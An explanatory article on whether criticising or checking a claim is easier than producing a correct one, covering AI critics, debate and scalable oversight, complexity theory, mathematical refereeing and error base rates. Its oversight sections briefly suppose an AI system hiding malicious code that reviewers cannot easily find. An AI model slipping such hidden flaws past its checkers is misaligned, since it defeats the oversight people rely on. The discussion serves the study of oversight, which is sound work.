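# Is it easier to criticise a claim than to make a correct one, and how can each be checked?

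## What is being compared when criticism is called easier than generation?

Criticism means saying that a particular claim or piece of work contains an error. Generation means producing something intended to be correct, such as an answer, a proof, a program or a forecast. Many people believe that criticism is easier. Computer scientists often hold a related belief, that verification (deciding whether a given claim or criticism is correct) is easier than generation. Everyday experience mostly supports these beliefs, since far more people can tell a good phone from a bad one than can build a phone. But the 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, by Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gives an exception: it is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a signature is really yours.

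The question matters for AI because people increasingly receive work from AI systems they could not have produced themselves, and someone still has to judge it. Leike listed "evaluation is easier than generation" among five reasons for optimism. If this is true, human researchers can leave much of the work to AI and spend their time evaluating it. They may also use AI critics, which are models that point out possible flaws in another model's output. These critics help only if enough of the alleged flaws are real and readers can tell which ones.

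### One proof, four tasks

Suppose a 50-page mathematical proof has one bad step, on page 31. Writing the proof was hard and may have taken years. Certifying a proof as correct is slow because a referee has to follow every step. Finding the bad step also takes skill, but the reader can skip around, test a lemma on an unusual special case, and stop as soon as something fails. Once someone has pointed out that line 12 of page 31 does not follow from line 11, a competent reader may need only minutes to agree.

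The example adapts one from Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), who compare confirming that a 50-page proof is entirely valid with checking one step that a critic has already flagged. They write in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that the first may be infeasible, while the second is "often tractable". Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had already separated all four tasks in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to answer a question, say whether an answer contains flaws, write a critique of an answer, and say whether a critique is valid and helpful. The tasks differ in what the model is given. A model that judges a critique has the question, the answer and the critique, so it doesn't have to search the answer for flaws itself.

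"Criticism is easier" can refer to several pairs of these tasks, and writers use it for different ones. Leike mostly compares making a correct claim with checking one. Saunders and colleagues remark that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs, which compares checking an alleged error with finding a real one. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, compare the same pair when they propose that a critique of a critique is easier than the critique itself, on the grounds that a critique of a proof has already picked out its key steps. In AI debate, two models argue in front of a judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, describe debate as resting on the hypothesis that finding flaws in wrong statements may be easier than verifying correct ones. This compares finding with checking and doesn't involve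 generation.

A result about one pair is weak evidence about the others. If a referee confirms in five minutes that there is an error on page 31, that doesn't show how long a reader would have needed to find it unaided. The usual order can even reverse. In one of Leike's cases, an AI system may have hidden something malicious in a program that the reviewer dares not run, and rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

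Checking a claim differs from finding an error in it, though the two tasks are nearly the same when the claim is false. A critic who searches a proof and finds no error has not shown that the proof is correct. Marro and colleagues state explicitly that an answer with no confirmed error has only survived scrutiny. A judge can also reject a flawed proof for a bad reason, such as an objection to a sound lemma, and still return the right verdict. Recchia and colleagues complain that most oversight experiments score only the verdict, so nobody learns whether the judges saw the true problem.

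### What the tasks have cost mathematicians

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 200 pages, and the journal's editor divided it among six reviewers. According to the science magazine Nautilus, one of them, Nick Katz, spent two months checking his section with a colleague, Luc Illusie. When they occasionally could not follow a line of reasoning, Katz emailed Wiles, who supplied a fix. Then one explanation did not satisfy them, and when Wiles looked again he saw a real gap.

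Confirming an alleged error can also take years. In 1998 the mathematician Carlos Simpson released an argument implying that the main result of a 1989 paper by Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov could not be true. In the lecture *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) recalled that he was sure until the autumn of 2013 that the paper was right. Simpson had a counterexample but could not say where the mistake in the paper was, so it was unclear whether the error was in his argument or in theirs. A correct counterexample disproves a theorem, but checking this one meant checking another difficult proof.

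The same lecture describes an error that took years to find. From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied another of Voevodsky's papers in seminars and built on it, but none of them noticed that a key lemma was false. Voevodsky discovered the mistake in 1999 or 2000, while lecturing on the material to an audience that included Pierre Deligne, who was taking notes and checking every step. One mathematician remembered these episodes because they were frightening, so they show how long finding and confirming errors can take, but not how long they usually take.

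Certifying a proof can become fast if the author writes it in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean, in which a small program called the kernel tests every inference. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the volunteer and professional communities around Lean certified it the next day. Producing it had taken months of work. Without needing to understand the argument, the people who certified it had to establish that the formal statement was the right one and that several independent checkers accepted the code.

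A human attempt at the same hypothesis appeared on the same day, in ordinary mathematical prose. Alessandro Masullo had spent 12 years on the 940-page draft, and Brian Conrad of Stanford had been studying it for months, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), a Chinese news report. Torres notes that about eight hours after the draft went online, the colleague who had posted it added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready and has a bunch of problems. The eight hours and Conrad's months are not a clean comparison between finding errors and certifying a proof, because Conrad had already given Masullo extensive feedback and the readers who reported problems did not have to vouch for the other 900-odd pages.

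### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Simpson's criticism took so long to settle because it lacked a good witness. A witness is a short piece of evidence, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that settles a claim or a criticism when someone checks it. In a clear example from experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. The critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. Anyone can test that by adding 5 and 9 and checking that nothing carries over from the column to the right. The researchers chose such tasks partly because critiques of them are easier to evaluate than the tasks themselves, so the example cannot show how common good witnesses are.

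The judge is the person or model that decides whether a claim or a criticism stands. In Marro and colleagues' scheme, a judge that can make only a limited effort can uphold a criticism, reject it or leave it unresolved. Simpson's criticism remained close to unresolved for fifteen years.

A material error is one large enough to change the conclusion or the use of the work. If a sign is misprinted but correct in the next line, a critic who reports the error is right, but the misprint affects neither. Marro and colleagues count a critique as successful only if the judge upholds at least one material error it reports, and they separately record critiques that fail because they concern only style. Voevodsky's false lemma falls somewhere between a material and an immaterial error. The lemma could not be repaired as stated, but a weaker one turned out to be enough for every application.

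Judges also disagree about where to draw this line. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), AI judges and a human grader reached different verdicts on 121 of 1,000 proofs. The AI judges passed 45 that the human failed and failed 76 that the human passed. The human had given 32 of those 45 a grade of 4 or 5 out of 7, meaning mostly right with gaps. The AI judges' scale had no such grades, so they had to round up or down. When a stronger model re-examined 40 of the disputed cases, its decisions typically depended on a single technical judgment, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

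The remaining terms are rates, and an invented example makes them easier to distinguish. A manuscript has 100 separate claims, 8 of which contain an error. A critic makes 10 criticisms, each of a different claim. A judge who makes no mistakes upholds 4 of them, and one of those 4 identifies a material error.

| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (also called precision) | Share of the criticisms made that prove right | 4 of 10, or 40% |
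| Hit rate for material errors | Share of the criticisms made that prove right and matter | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| Recall | Share of the errors present that the critic finds | 4 of 8, or 50% |
| False alarm rate | Share of the sound claims that the critic wrongly faults | 6 of 92, or about 6.5% |

This critic leaves more than 93% of the sound claims alone, yet most of its objections are wrong. The first figure is a share of the sound claims, and the second is a share of the objections. The hit rate also depends on the error base rate (here 8 in 100), so a critic's record on one body of work may not carry over to another. The AI judges failed 76 proofs that the human passed. If the human's grades are correct, the judges' false alarm rate is 76 divided by the number of proofs the human passed, not by 1,000.

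Recall can be measured only if somebody knows about all 8 errors, and with a real manuscript nobody does. For this reason, Recchia and colleagues built datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with expert annotations that either confirm a solution or identify what is wrong with it. Such labels are expensive, and much of the research on oversight has done without them.

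### Effort is one measure of difficulty and reliability is another

Calling a task easy may mean that it takes little time or that people who attempt it usually succeed. Leike's example of peer review has figures for both. Leike estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes upwards of 1,000 hours, while four reviews at three hours each take 12, a ratio of roughly 80 to 1. As for reliability, separate committees reviewing the same papers agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, which makes the 77% less impressive than Leike finds it. Agreement that a paper should be accepted also doesn't establish that its results are correct.

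Criticism can do very well by the first measure and poorly by the second. "Step 31 does not follow" takes ten seconds to type and can be said of any proof. Saunders and colleagues made their models write a critique even when the answer was perfect, and used separate scores to tell whether the answer had flaws and whether the critique was good. Without a filter like that, whoever reads the criticisms has to sort the good from the bad. Suppose each of the 10 criticisms in the example above took 5 minutes to write and 30 minutes to check. Finding the 4 real errors would take 350 minutes, 300 of them the judge's, or about 88 minutes per error. In general, if a criticism takes time *w* to write and *c* to check, and the hit rate is *h*, each real error takes (*w* + *c*)/*h* to find. In this example, writing faster would barely reduce that time, whereas being right twice as often would halve it.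 Oliver Habryka appealed to this imbalance between writing and checking in a dispute with Zack M. Davis on the forum LessWrong about what critics owe the people they criticise.

Wen and colleagues measured time and accuracy separately, with 32 human participants and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered a question directly, others criticised two earlier answers before giving their own, and others saw the two answers along with two critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91% over the three stages, while the average time barely changed, from 14.6 minutes to 14.6 to 15.5. On Chinese reading comprehension, accuracy rose from 72% to 84% and the time fell from 17.8 minutes to 10.3. The later stages were therefore easier in both subjects if measured by accuracy, but only in reading if measured by time.

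The later participants had a head start because they were reading other people's work. The researchers estimate that one critique of critiques takes about as much labour as five direct answers. It beat a majority vote of five direct answers by about 9 percentage points in mathematics and by under 2 on a set of 64 visual puzzles, a difference of about one question. The scores also measure whether participants reached the right answer to the exam question, which they could do without correctly judging any particular alleged error.

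## Does theory show that checking is easier than finding?

The most exact version of the belief that checking is easier than finding comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work it takes to solve a problem. Most people in the field accept that version, but nobody has proved it, and it covers only questions of a certain form.

### Short witnesses for "yes" and for "no"

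The theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how fast the work of answering them grows as they get bigger. A question about *n* objects is in the class P if some algorithm always answers it in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "quick". The class NP requires only that every "yes" answer have a witness that someone can check in polynomial time, whether or not there is a quick way to find it. The class coNP requires the same of "no" answers.

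Suppose we want to know whether a map of 100 countries, each in one piece, can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match. There are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, ways to assign the colours. But the map has at most 294 pairs of neighbours, so anyone given a successful colouring can confirm it within an hour. One example is enough because the claim is that such a colouring *exists*. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives a similar case in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, in which Meta wants to know whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but someone given 300 names has only 44,850 friendships to look up.

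A "no" is harder to support. If three colours are not enough, every one of those 5 × 10⁴⁷ colourings gives some pair of neighbours the same colour. Some maps have a short proof of this. Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another, so any map that shows them needs four colours. The United States also needs four, because Nevada's five neighbours form a ring around it, and the two colours left after colouring Nevada cannot alternate around a ring of five. But a map can need more than three colours without containing any small obstruction like these, and nobody knows a kind of short refutation that works for all such maps. If there were one, NP and coNP would be the same class, because any question in NP can be rewritten as a question about colouring.

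The length of a refutation also depends on the logical system used to write it. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a web page about open problems, gives the example of *n* + 1 pigeons that must fit into *n* holes, one to a hole. Counting shows at once that they can't, yet in some weak logical systems every proof of this is exponentially long.

The claim "this program is right on every input", by contrast, is easier to refute than to confirm. One failing input refutes it, but testing every input is usually hopeless. For example, a routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. A programmer may be able to prove the routine correct by reasoning about its code, but no method can do this for all programs.

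A failing input shows that a program is wrong only if someone can tell that the output is wrong. Suppose a program reports whether three colours are enough for a map. A critic can show that a "no" is wrong by colouring the map with three colours. To show that a "yes" is wrong, the critic has to prove that no such colouring exists, which is the hard problem again.

| Claim | Short witness if true | Short witness if false |
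|---|---|---|
| Three colours are enough for this map | A colouring | None known in general |
| These users include 300 mutual friends | The 300 names | None known in general |
| This program is right on every input | None known in general | A failing input, if the right output is easy to recognise |

A critic can attack a claim or the witness offered for it. The objection that neighbouring Belgium and Germany are both red takes a second to check and rules out that colouring, though another might still work. Similarly, an error can invalidate a proof without settling whether the theorem is true.

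Many claims outside mathematics combine the two forms, such as "*there is* a dose that helps *every* patient." Someone who proposes a dose still has to show that it helps all patients, and a critic who finds a patient it doesn't help has ruled out only that dose. The complexity results about AI debate apply to questions that alternate between the two forms many times, such as whether White can force a win at chess.

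### How much of this is proved?

The P versus NP problem is whether NP contains any question outside P, and it remained open in early December 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. They quote the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who now feels that a proof is not far off. Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, from people or machines.

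In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, a few hours apart, proved a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns computations that use only addition and multiplication. They showed that computing the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table of numbers takes more than polynomially many such steps. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that this leaves P versus NP open because ordinary programs can do things other than add and multiply, which may make them much more powerful. Also, the nearest equivalent for ordinary computation would be about counting all the solutions to a problem, which is at least as hard as finding one.

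We would learn little about any particular map or program even from a proof that P ≠ NP, because the classes describe how the time needed for the hardest cases grows with their size. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or the classes could differ while existing software handles the cases people care about.

The gap can also turn out smaller than experts had assumed. Many results in the field rested on the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables, each involving three of them, can all hold at once. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ time, for some constant *c* above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new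 algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any such exponential, though still faster than any polynomial. The algorithm also applies to map colouring, since conditions on 3*n* variables can describe a map of *n* countries. It shortens proofs of a "no" answer too, because a complete record of its run is such a proof, but the record is still much too long to count as a short witness. The algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a list of cities).

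### Wentworth's argument that checking is not easier in general

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people have drawn too much from P versus NP. NP is by definition the class of questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check. So P ≠ NP would show only that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy, which is a much weaker claim than that checking is easier in general.

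His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

Suppose an automatic checker always finishes and never certifies a program that runs for ever. Somebody could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops for ever if the checker certifies it, and otherwise stops. The checker can't certify this program, because the program would then run for ever. So the checker finishes without certifying it, and the program stops. Whoever wrote the program knows that it stops, but the checker can't confirm it.

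Several commenters on Wentworth's argument objected that it compares two unlike tasks. The writer has to produce only one halting program and may choose an easy one, whereas the checker in Turing's theorem has to decide whether any given program halts. If the writer submits a program with no loops or recursive calls, anyone can see that it halts. The self-referring program is harder only for the checker it was built to defeat, and a person who trusts that checker can follow the reasoning above and see that the program halts.

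One commenter had a better example, which is to multiply two large primes and then ask someone else to confirm that the product has exactly two prime factors. The imbalance is noticeable even with small primes. Computing 1,009 × 1,013 = 1,022,117 takes one multiplication, but someone who starts from 1,022,117 and tries the primes in order succeeds only on the 169th. With primes of several hundred digits, no publicly known method can recover the factors in a practical time on an ordinary computer. Online encryption depends on this, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. In November 2026 there were rumours that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, but the company announced only an attack on a little-used encryption method. The attack needs a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

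Here the maker and the checker deal with the same object, so the objection to the halting example doesn't apply. Generation is easier than verification when the checker has only the product.

### Asking for the evidence, or for something clearer

If the maker of a number supplies its two prime factors, a checker can quickly multiply them and test whether each is prime. The question of whether a number is the product of exactly two primes is therefore in NP. It is also in coNP, because a full list of prime factors can show that a number does not have exactly two. Checking is hard here only because the maker knows the primes and has not revealed them.

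Commenters made the same reply about halting programs. In complexity theory, verifying means checking a claim together with its witness, and Wentworth's program writer supplies no witness. One commenter asked how the writer knows that the program halts. If the writer has a proof, the writer has already checked it as part of the work. If the writer followed a trusted procedure, a record of that procedure can take the place of a proof. Another commenter added that the recipient can send back any program whose proof is too hard to check, but admitted that this makes checking easy almost by definition.

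A general result supports this reply. Suppose an algorithm finds a proof whenever one exists and reports when there is none. A checker with the same algorithm can ignore the proof it receives and run the algorithm instead, so with a suitable choice of proof system, checking is never harder than finding. The result is correct, but it assumes that the checker can do whatever the generator can. For example, a referee of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have to be able to find a proof without his help.

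Asking for a proof works best where a computer can check it, as with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, warns in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that Lean might verify a different theorem from the one intended. A great deal of work also has no formal statement, since nobody can write down in Lean what makes business advice good, for example.

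Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that people can mostly avoid the cases that are hard to check. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and someone brings one of 6.0000001 inches, you'd need very precise instruments to check it, and perhaps a more exact definition of "tall". But you could ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, if you ask for a program that halts and get one that searches the standard axioms of arithmetic for a contradiction, you can ask the writer to try again.

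Rejecting whatever is unclear works when many different things would do, as with sand and halting programs, but not when the question is about one particular thing. A mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true can't ask for a clearer conjecture instead, and a hospital that already runs a program needs to know whether *that* program is safe. Rejecting unclear work also means rejecting some correct work. How much that matters depends on how easily the other side can produce a clearer version.

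Christiano conceded one important exception: it is much harder to establish that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software. He attributed this to the attacker's advantage, since an attacker can hide a flaw in one place but the defender has to cover every place. But he argued that a correct report of a flaw is usually quite easy to confirm. Confirming it takes one working attack, whereas showing that a program has no security flaw means ruling out every possible attack. The hard part is then finding the flaws, which he expects AI systems to help with.

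To judge reports correctly, a judge must reject false ones as well as accept true ones. A working attack confirms a true report, but no equally short demonstration shows that a vague report is false. If someone says only that there is a flaw somewhere in the login code, a judge could refute the claim only by proving the code secure. In practice the judge can set aside any report that comes without a demonstration. This keeps the work manageable but loses true reports from people who noticed a real weakness and couldn't exploit it.

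### Adversaries, unnoticed counterexamples and juries

Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when the checker's method has to work for every input, especially when an adversary chooses the inputs. Sending back unclear work is then much less promising, because an adversary would look for work that seems clear but is wrong, and the recipient would have no reason to send it back.

Wentworth also disputed Christiano's everyday examples. Christiano had said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth replied that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing one problem meant a death sentence, he argued, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if including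 one error carried the same penalty. He claimed only that investigators have a meaningful chance of catching fraud, which he thought was enough for delegating work to AI.

The death-sentence comparison doesn't settle much, because it raises the standard for both jobs without showing which becomes harder. Wentworth's point about adversaries is stronger. Christiano responded that if someone hid a trick in a program, another person could very probably point it out, and he would then stop regarding the program as obviously fine. But that other person has to find the trick first, and being able to confirm a flaw quickly doesn't help if nobody reports it. A commenter similarly objected that an AI could keep reporting problems and people could keep fixing them without ever having good reason to think none were left.

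Christiano asked for an example of a software flaw that is really hard to confirm even after someone has described it. Wentworth answered that if such flaws existed, he would mostly expect not to notice them, and that even if someone presented one, it would be hard to verify that it was an example. So the lack of examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

How weak this evidence is depends on how easily people would recognise such flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software people have studied is equally likely to contain 20 such flaws or none. If people had a 5% chance of recognising each flaw, they would have a 36% chance of missing all 20, so seeing none would raise the probability that there are none only from 50% to about 74%. If they had a 50% chance of recognising each flaw, their chance of missing all 20 would be about one in a million.

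Christiano had good reasons to think that the flaws would be fairly visible. Some flaws take longer to confirm than others, so one can look for those that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred, and see whether the harder ones are common. One can also ask people to construct hard cases. Christiano had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. In software, even if nobody can follow a critic's explanation, the critic can still prove the point by carrying out the attack. Wentworth's argument is therefore weaker for software than for fields that have no comparable test. Mathematics has at least one example of the kind Christiano wanted. Simpson's correct argument against Voevodsky and Kapranov's paper remained unsettled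 for fifteen years, though the example also shows that people can eventually recognise such cases.

Wentworth's other evidence was that juries are notoriously unreliable. He took this to suggest that one lawyer can sometimes point out the hole in another's case without an ordinary person being able to verify it. A commenter replied that juries might be unreliable because courts explain the criteria badly or jurors ignore them, and that the example would support Wentworth only if jurors sincerely tried to apply the criteria and failed. The jurors would also have to misjudge the arguments they heard, not just get the facts of the case wrong. Wentworth gave no data that would separate these explanations, so the jury example adds little support to his claim.

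Another commenter suggested that the two sides were defending different claims, both probably true. One is that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one. The other is that noticing that an example matters is harder than confirming it once someone has pointed it out. This seems right, so Wentworth has a sound objection to the general slogan, and Christiano has a good case that people can usually confirm a software flaw once they have a precise report of it.

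### Popper's asymmetry and the trouble with failed predictions

Philosophers of science described a similar imbalance before complexity theory existed. In the 1930s Karl Popper argued that no number of observations can verify a universal law, such as "all swans are white", but a single contrary observation, such as a black swan, can refute it. The reverse holds for "there is a black swan", which one sighting would verify but no number of white swans could refute. Popper's point is about logic rather than effort, so it would hold even for someone with unlimited time.

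In 1906, Pierre Duhem pointed out that a scientific theory rarely predicts anything by itself. It also needs assumptions about the instruments, the starting conditions and whatever else might interfere. If theory *T* and assumptions *A* together imply a result that doesn't occur, then at least one of them is false, but logic alone can't show which. W. V. Quine later extended this argument from physics to knowledge in general.

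Astronomers met both possibilities in the nineteenth century. Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted, because the calculations wrongly assumed that no unknown planet was pulling on it. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846, close to where new calculations had placed it. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and some astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein showed in 1915 that the error was in Newton's theory. In both cases astronomers could confirm fairly easily that the prediction had failed, but confirming that Newton's theory was wrong took decades of looking for a planet and then a better theory.

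## Why are many criticisms wrong even when errors are easy to find?

When errors are rare, most of a critic's objections can be wrong even if the critic seldom objects to sound work, as in the invented manuscript of 100 claims. The critic has many more chances to object to a sound claim by mistake than to catch a faulty one.

### The hit rate depends on how many errors there are

Suppose a critic reads 1,000 claims, 200 of which contain an error, and objects to 80% of the faulty claims and 10% of the sound ones. The critic makes 160 correct objections and 80 mistaken ones, so 67% of the objections are correct. If only 20 of the claims contain an error, the same critic objects to 16 faulty claims and 98 sound ones, so only 14% of the objections are correct.

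The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which tells us how likely something is once we have a piece of evidence about it. Here the evidence is that the critic objected. The share of all claims that are faulty and draw an objection is the recall times the base rate. The share that are sound and draw an objection is the false alarm rate times (1 − base rate). Every objection falls into one of these two groups, so:

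hit rate = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Recall here means the chance that the critic objects to a faulty claim, even for the wrong reason. If the judge also requires the right reason, fewer of these objections will count.

The errors left in good work may also be harder to spot, as seems to happen when AI models get stronger. If critics catch only 50% of the errors, the share of their criticisms that are correct drops to about 9%.

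| Faulty claims per 1,000 | Recall | Correct objections | Mistaken objections | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 20 | 80% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 98 | 9% |

A critic can therefore look worse because the work has improved. This critic objects to the same share of sound claims as before, but an author who sees the hit rate fall from 67% to 9% might conclude that the critic has become careless.

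Catching more of the faulty claims wouldn't help much. Even if the critic caught all 20, only 17% of the objections would be right, because the 98 false alarms would remain. For half the objections to be right, the critic would have to be 49 times as likely to object to a faulty claim as to a sound one. A critic who caught 80% of the faulty claims could therefore object to only about 1.6% of the sound ones.

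*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested AI models that look for made-up or garbled references in scientific papers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 48% of the false references and 5% of the genuine ones. In the main test set, 54% of the references were false, so about 92% of its flags were right. But the researchers take 2% as a realistic figure for a conference, and at that rate about 16% of its flags would be right. No other model they ranked did better. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 91% of the false references but also 70% of the genuine ones, so at the 2% rate fewer than 3% of its flags would be right. Newer models may raise fewer false alarms, but the share of their flags that are right will still depend on how rare false references are.

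Criticism can be worthwhile even when most of it is wrong. In breast screening, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*, cancer might be present on 0.5% of images, while 5–10% of cases look suspicious enough for more tests. If those figures are comparable, at least nine in ten of the suspicions are wrong. Doctors accept this because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test. An error as minor as a misplaced comma in a manuscript wouldn't justify the same effort.

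The formula holds recall and the false alarm rate fixed, but people can change how readily they call something an error as errors become rarer. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), novices and medical professionals tried to pick out abnormal white blood cells. When abnormal cells became rarer and participants learned after each answer whether it was right, both groups grew more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, which means more misses. Without feedback, their reluctance changed little or not at all.

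Lyu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments without feedback in which people's standards moved the other way. When unethical research proposals became rare, participants began to judge more of the ambiguous ones unethical. This second effect is weaker and less consistent. But many critics get little prompt feedback, and if they start counting smaller things as faults, their false alarm rate will rise as the work improves.

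### Long works probably contain an error somewhere

If a report makes 50 independent claims and each is 98% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A critic who says there is a mistake somewhere in the report therefore has about a 64% chance of being right, even without having read it. But if the critic picks a claim at random and says that it is wrong, that chance falls to 2%.

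A critic who catches 80% of errors and wrongly objects to 10% of correct claims would make, on average, between five and six objections to such a report, and fewer than one would be correct. There is about a 55% chance that at least one objection is correct. The critic can then be right that the report had an error even though the author is right that most of the objections were wrong.

The 64% figure is correct only if the claims are independent. Errors often have a common cause, such as a misread data file, which concentrates them in fewer reports. In the extreme case, where the 50 claims are either all right or all wrong, the chance that a report contains an error is only 2%.

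The error may also be too small to matter. If one error in ten (an invented figure) is large enough to matter, the chance that the report contains such an error is about 10%. The chance is much higher if the conclusion depends on all 50 claims, as it can in a long proof.

### Generic objections, rewards for quantity and leading questions

Some objections apply to almost anything. "It need not be so" is true of nearly every claim about the world, and "the sample could have been larger" is true of nearly every survey. A critic who makes such an objection to everything has 100% recall and a 100% false alarm rate. The formula then gives a hit rate equal to the base rate, so we learn nothing from the objection. Several small models in Kim and colleagues' tests behaved almost like this. They flagged more than 95% of the references, so at a 2% base rate about 2% of their flags would be right.

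A critic can test an objection by asking whether it would apply equally well to a sound claim. "The survey reached 40 people and the reported difference is two of them" passes that test. Kim and colleagues propose a similar test for references. Models with access to publication databases tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, though each database lacks many real papers. With this access, the false alarm rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose to about 3.4 times its earlier level. The researchers recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or its details contradict a record, and leaving other cases to a person.

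Authors can also prevent some criticisms by not presenting their claims as certain. In the LessWrong dispute about what critics owe authors, one participant pointed out that "it ain't necessarily so" is no objection to an author who never claimed that it was necessarily so. Qualifying a claim is a good idea if the author really is unsure, but an author who qualifies everything may end up with claims too weak to be useful.

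Rewarding reviewers for the number of objections they make also lowers the share that are right. Suppose a reviewer has thought of 3 objections that are each 80% likely to be right and 12 that are each 10% likely. If the reviewer makes only the first 3, 80% will be right on average. If the reviewer makes all 15, the average falls to 24%, but a reviewer who wants to look thorough, or whose pay depends on the count, will make all 15.

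Scoring critics only on the real errors they find doesn't discourage wrong criticisms, because doubtful objections don't lower the score. In Kim and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the false references and wrongly flagged only 15% of the genuine ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 raised many false alarms, but it would score slightly higher by this measure because it caught slightly more of the false references.

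A better rule is to reward objections that the judge upholds and penalise those the judge rejects. If the penalty equals the reward, a reviewer gains on average only from objections that are more likely right than wrong. The reviewer would then drop the 12 doubtful objections, which on average include 1.2 real errors. Where a missed error could be dangerous, a penalty of a tenth of the reward would make even those objections worth raising. The judge must also be competent, or the rule will discourage correct criticisms that are hard to confirm, such as Simpson's counterexample to Voevodsky and Kapranov's result.

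Leading questions cause a different problem, because they never state an error that anyone could check. If a critic asks "Have you thought about who dropped out of the study?", the author has to guess the objection and answer it, and may then hear that the critic meant something else. Habryka argued that outside technical fields a critique is usually a request for a long exchange. Critics can gain by staying vague, because readers then assume the criticism is about whatever they think is the weakest part of the work. Others in the discussion disagreed, arguing that most critics simply want to point out a mistake, and that a leading question can alert other readers to an objection they can assess for themselves.

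A critic can usually fix a leading question by rewriting it as a statement, such as "A third of the patients dropped out, and if most of them got worse, the drug has no effect." The statement takes longer to write, but the author then knows what to check. People who don't know the answer should still be able to ask, as Katz did when he emailed Wiles.

### Wrong claims can also be cheap to make and costly to refute

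Critics have the same complaint about authors. In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, an adage now known as Brandolini's law. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a video that he estimated had taken a pineapple importer 15 minutes to make. With eight-hour days, that is a ratio of nearly 100 to 1.

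A criticism is also a claim, so the law can work against authors as well as critics. Both have to deal with wrong statements that took the other side little effort to make. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) applies the law to research papers written by AI, which could overwhelm the people who have to refute them.

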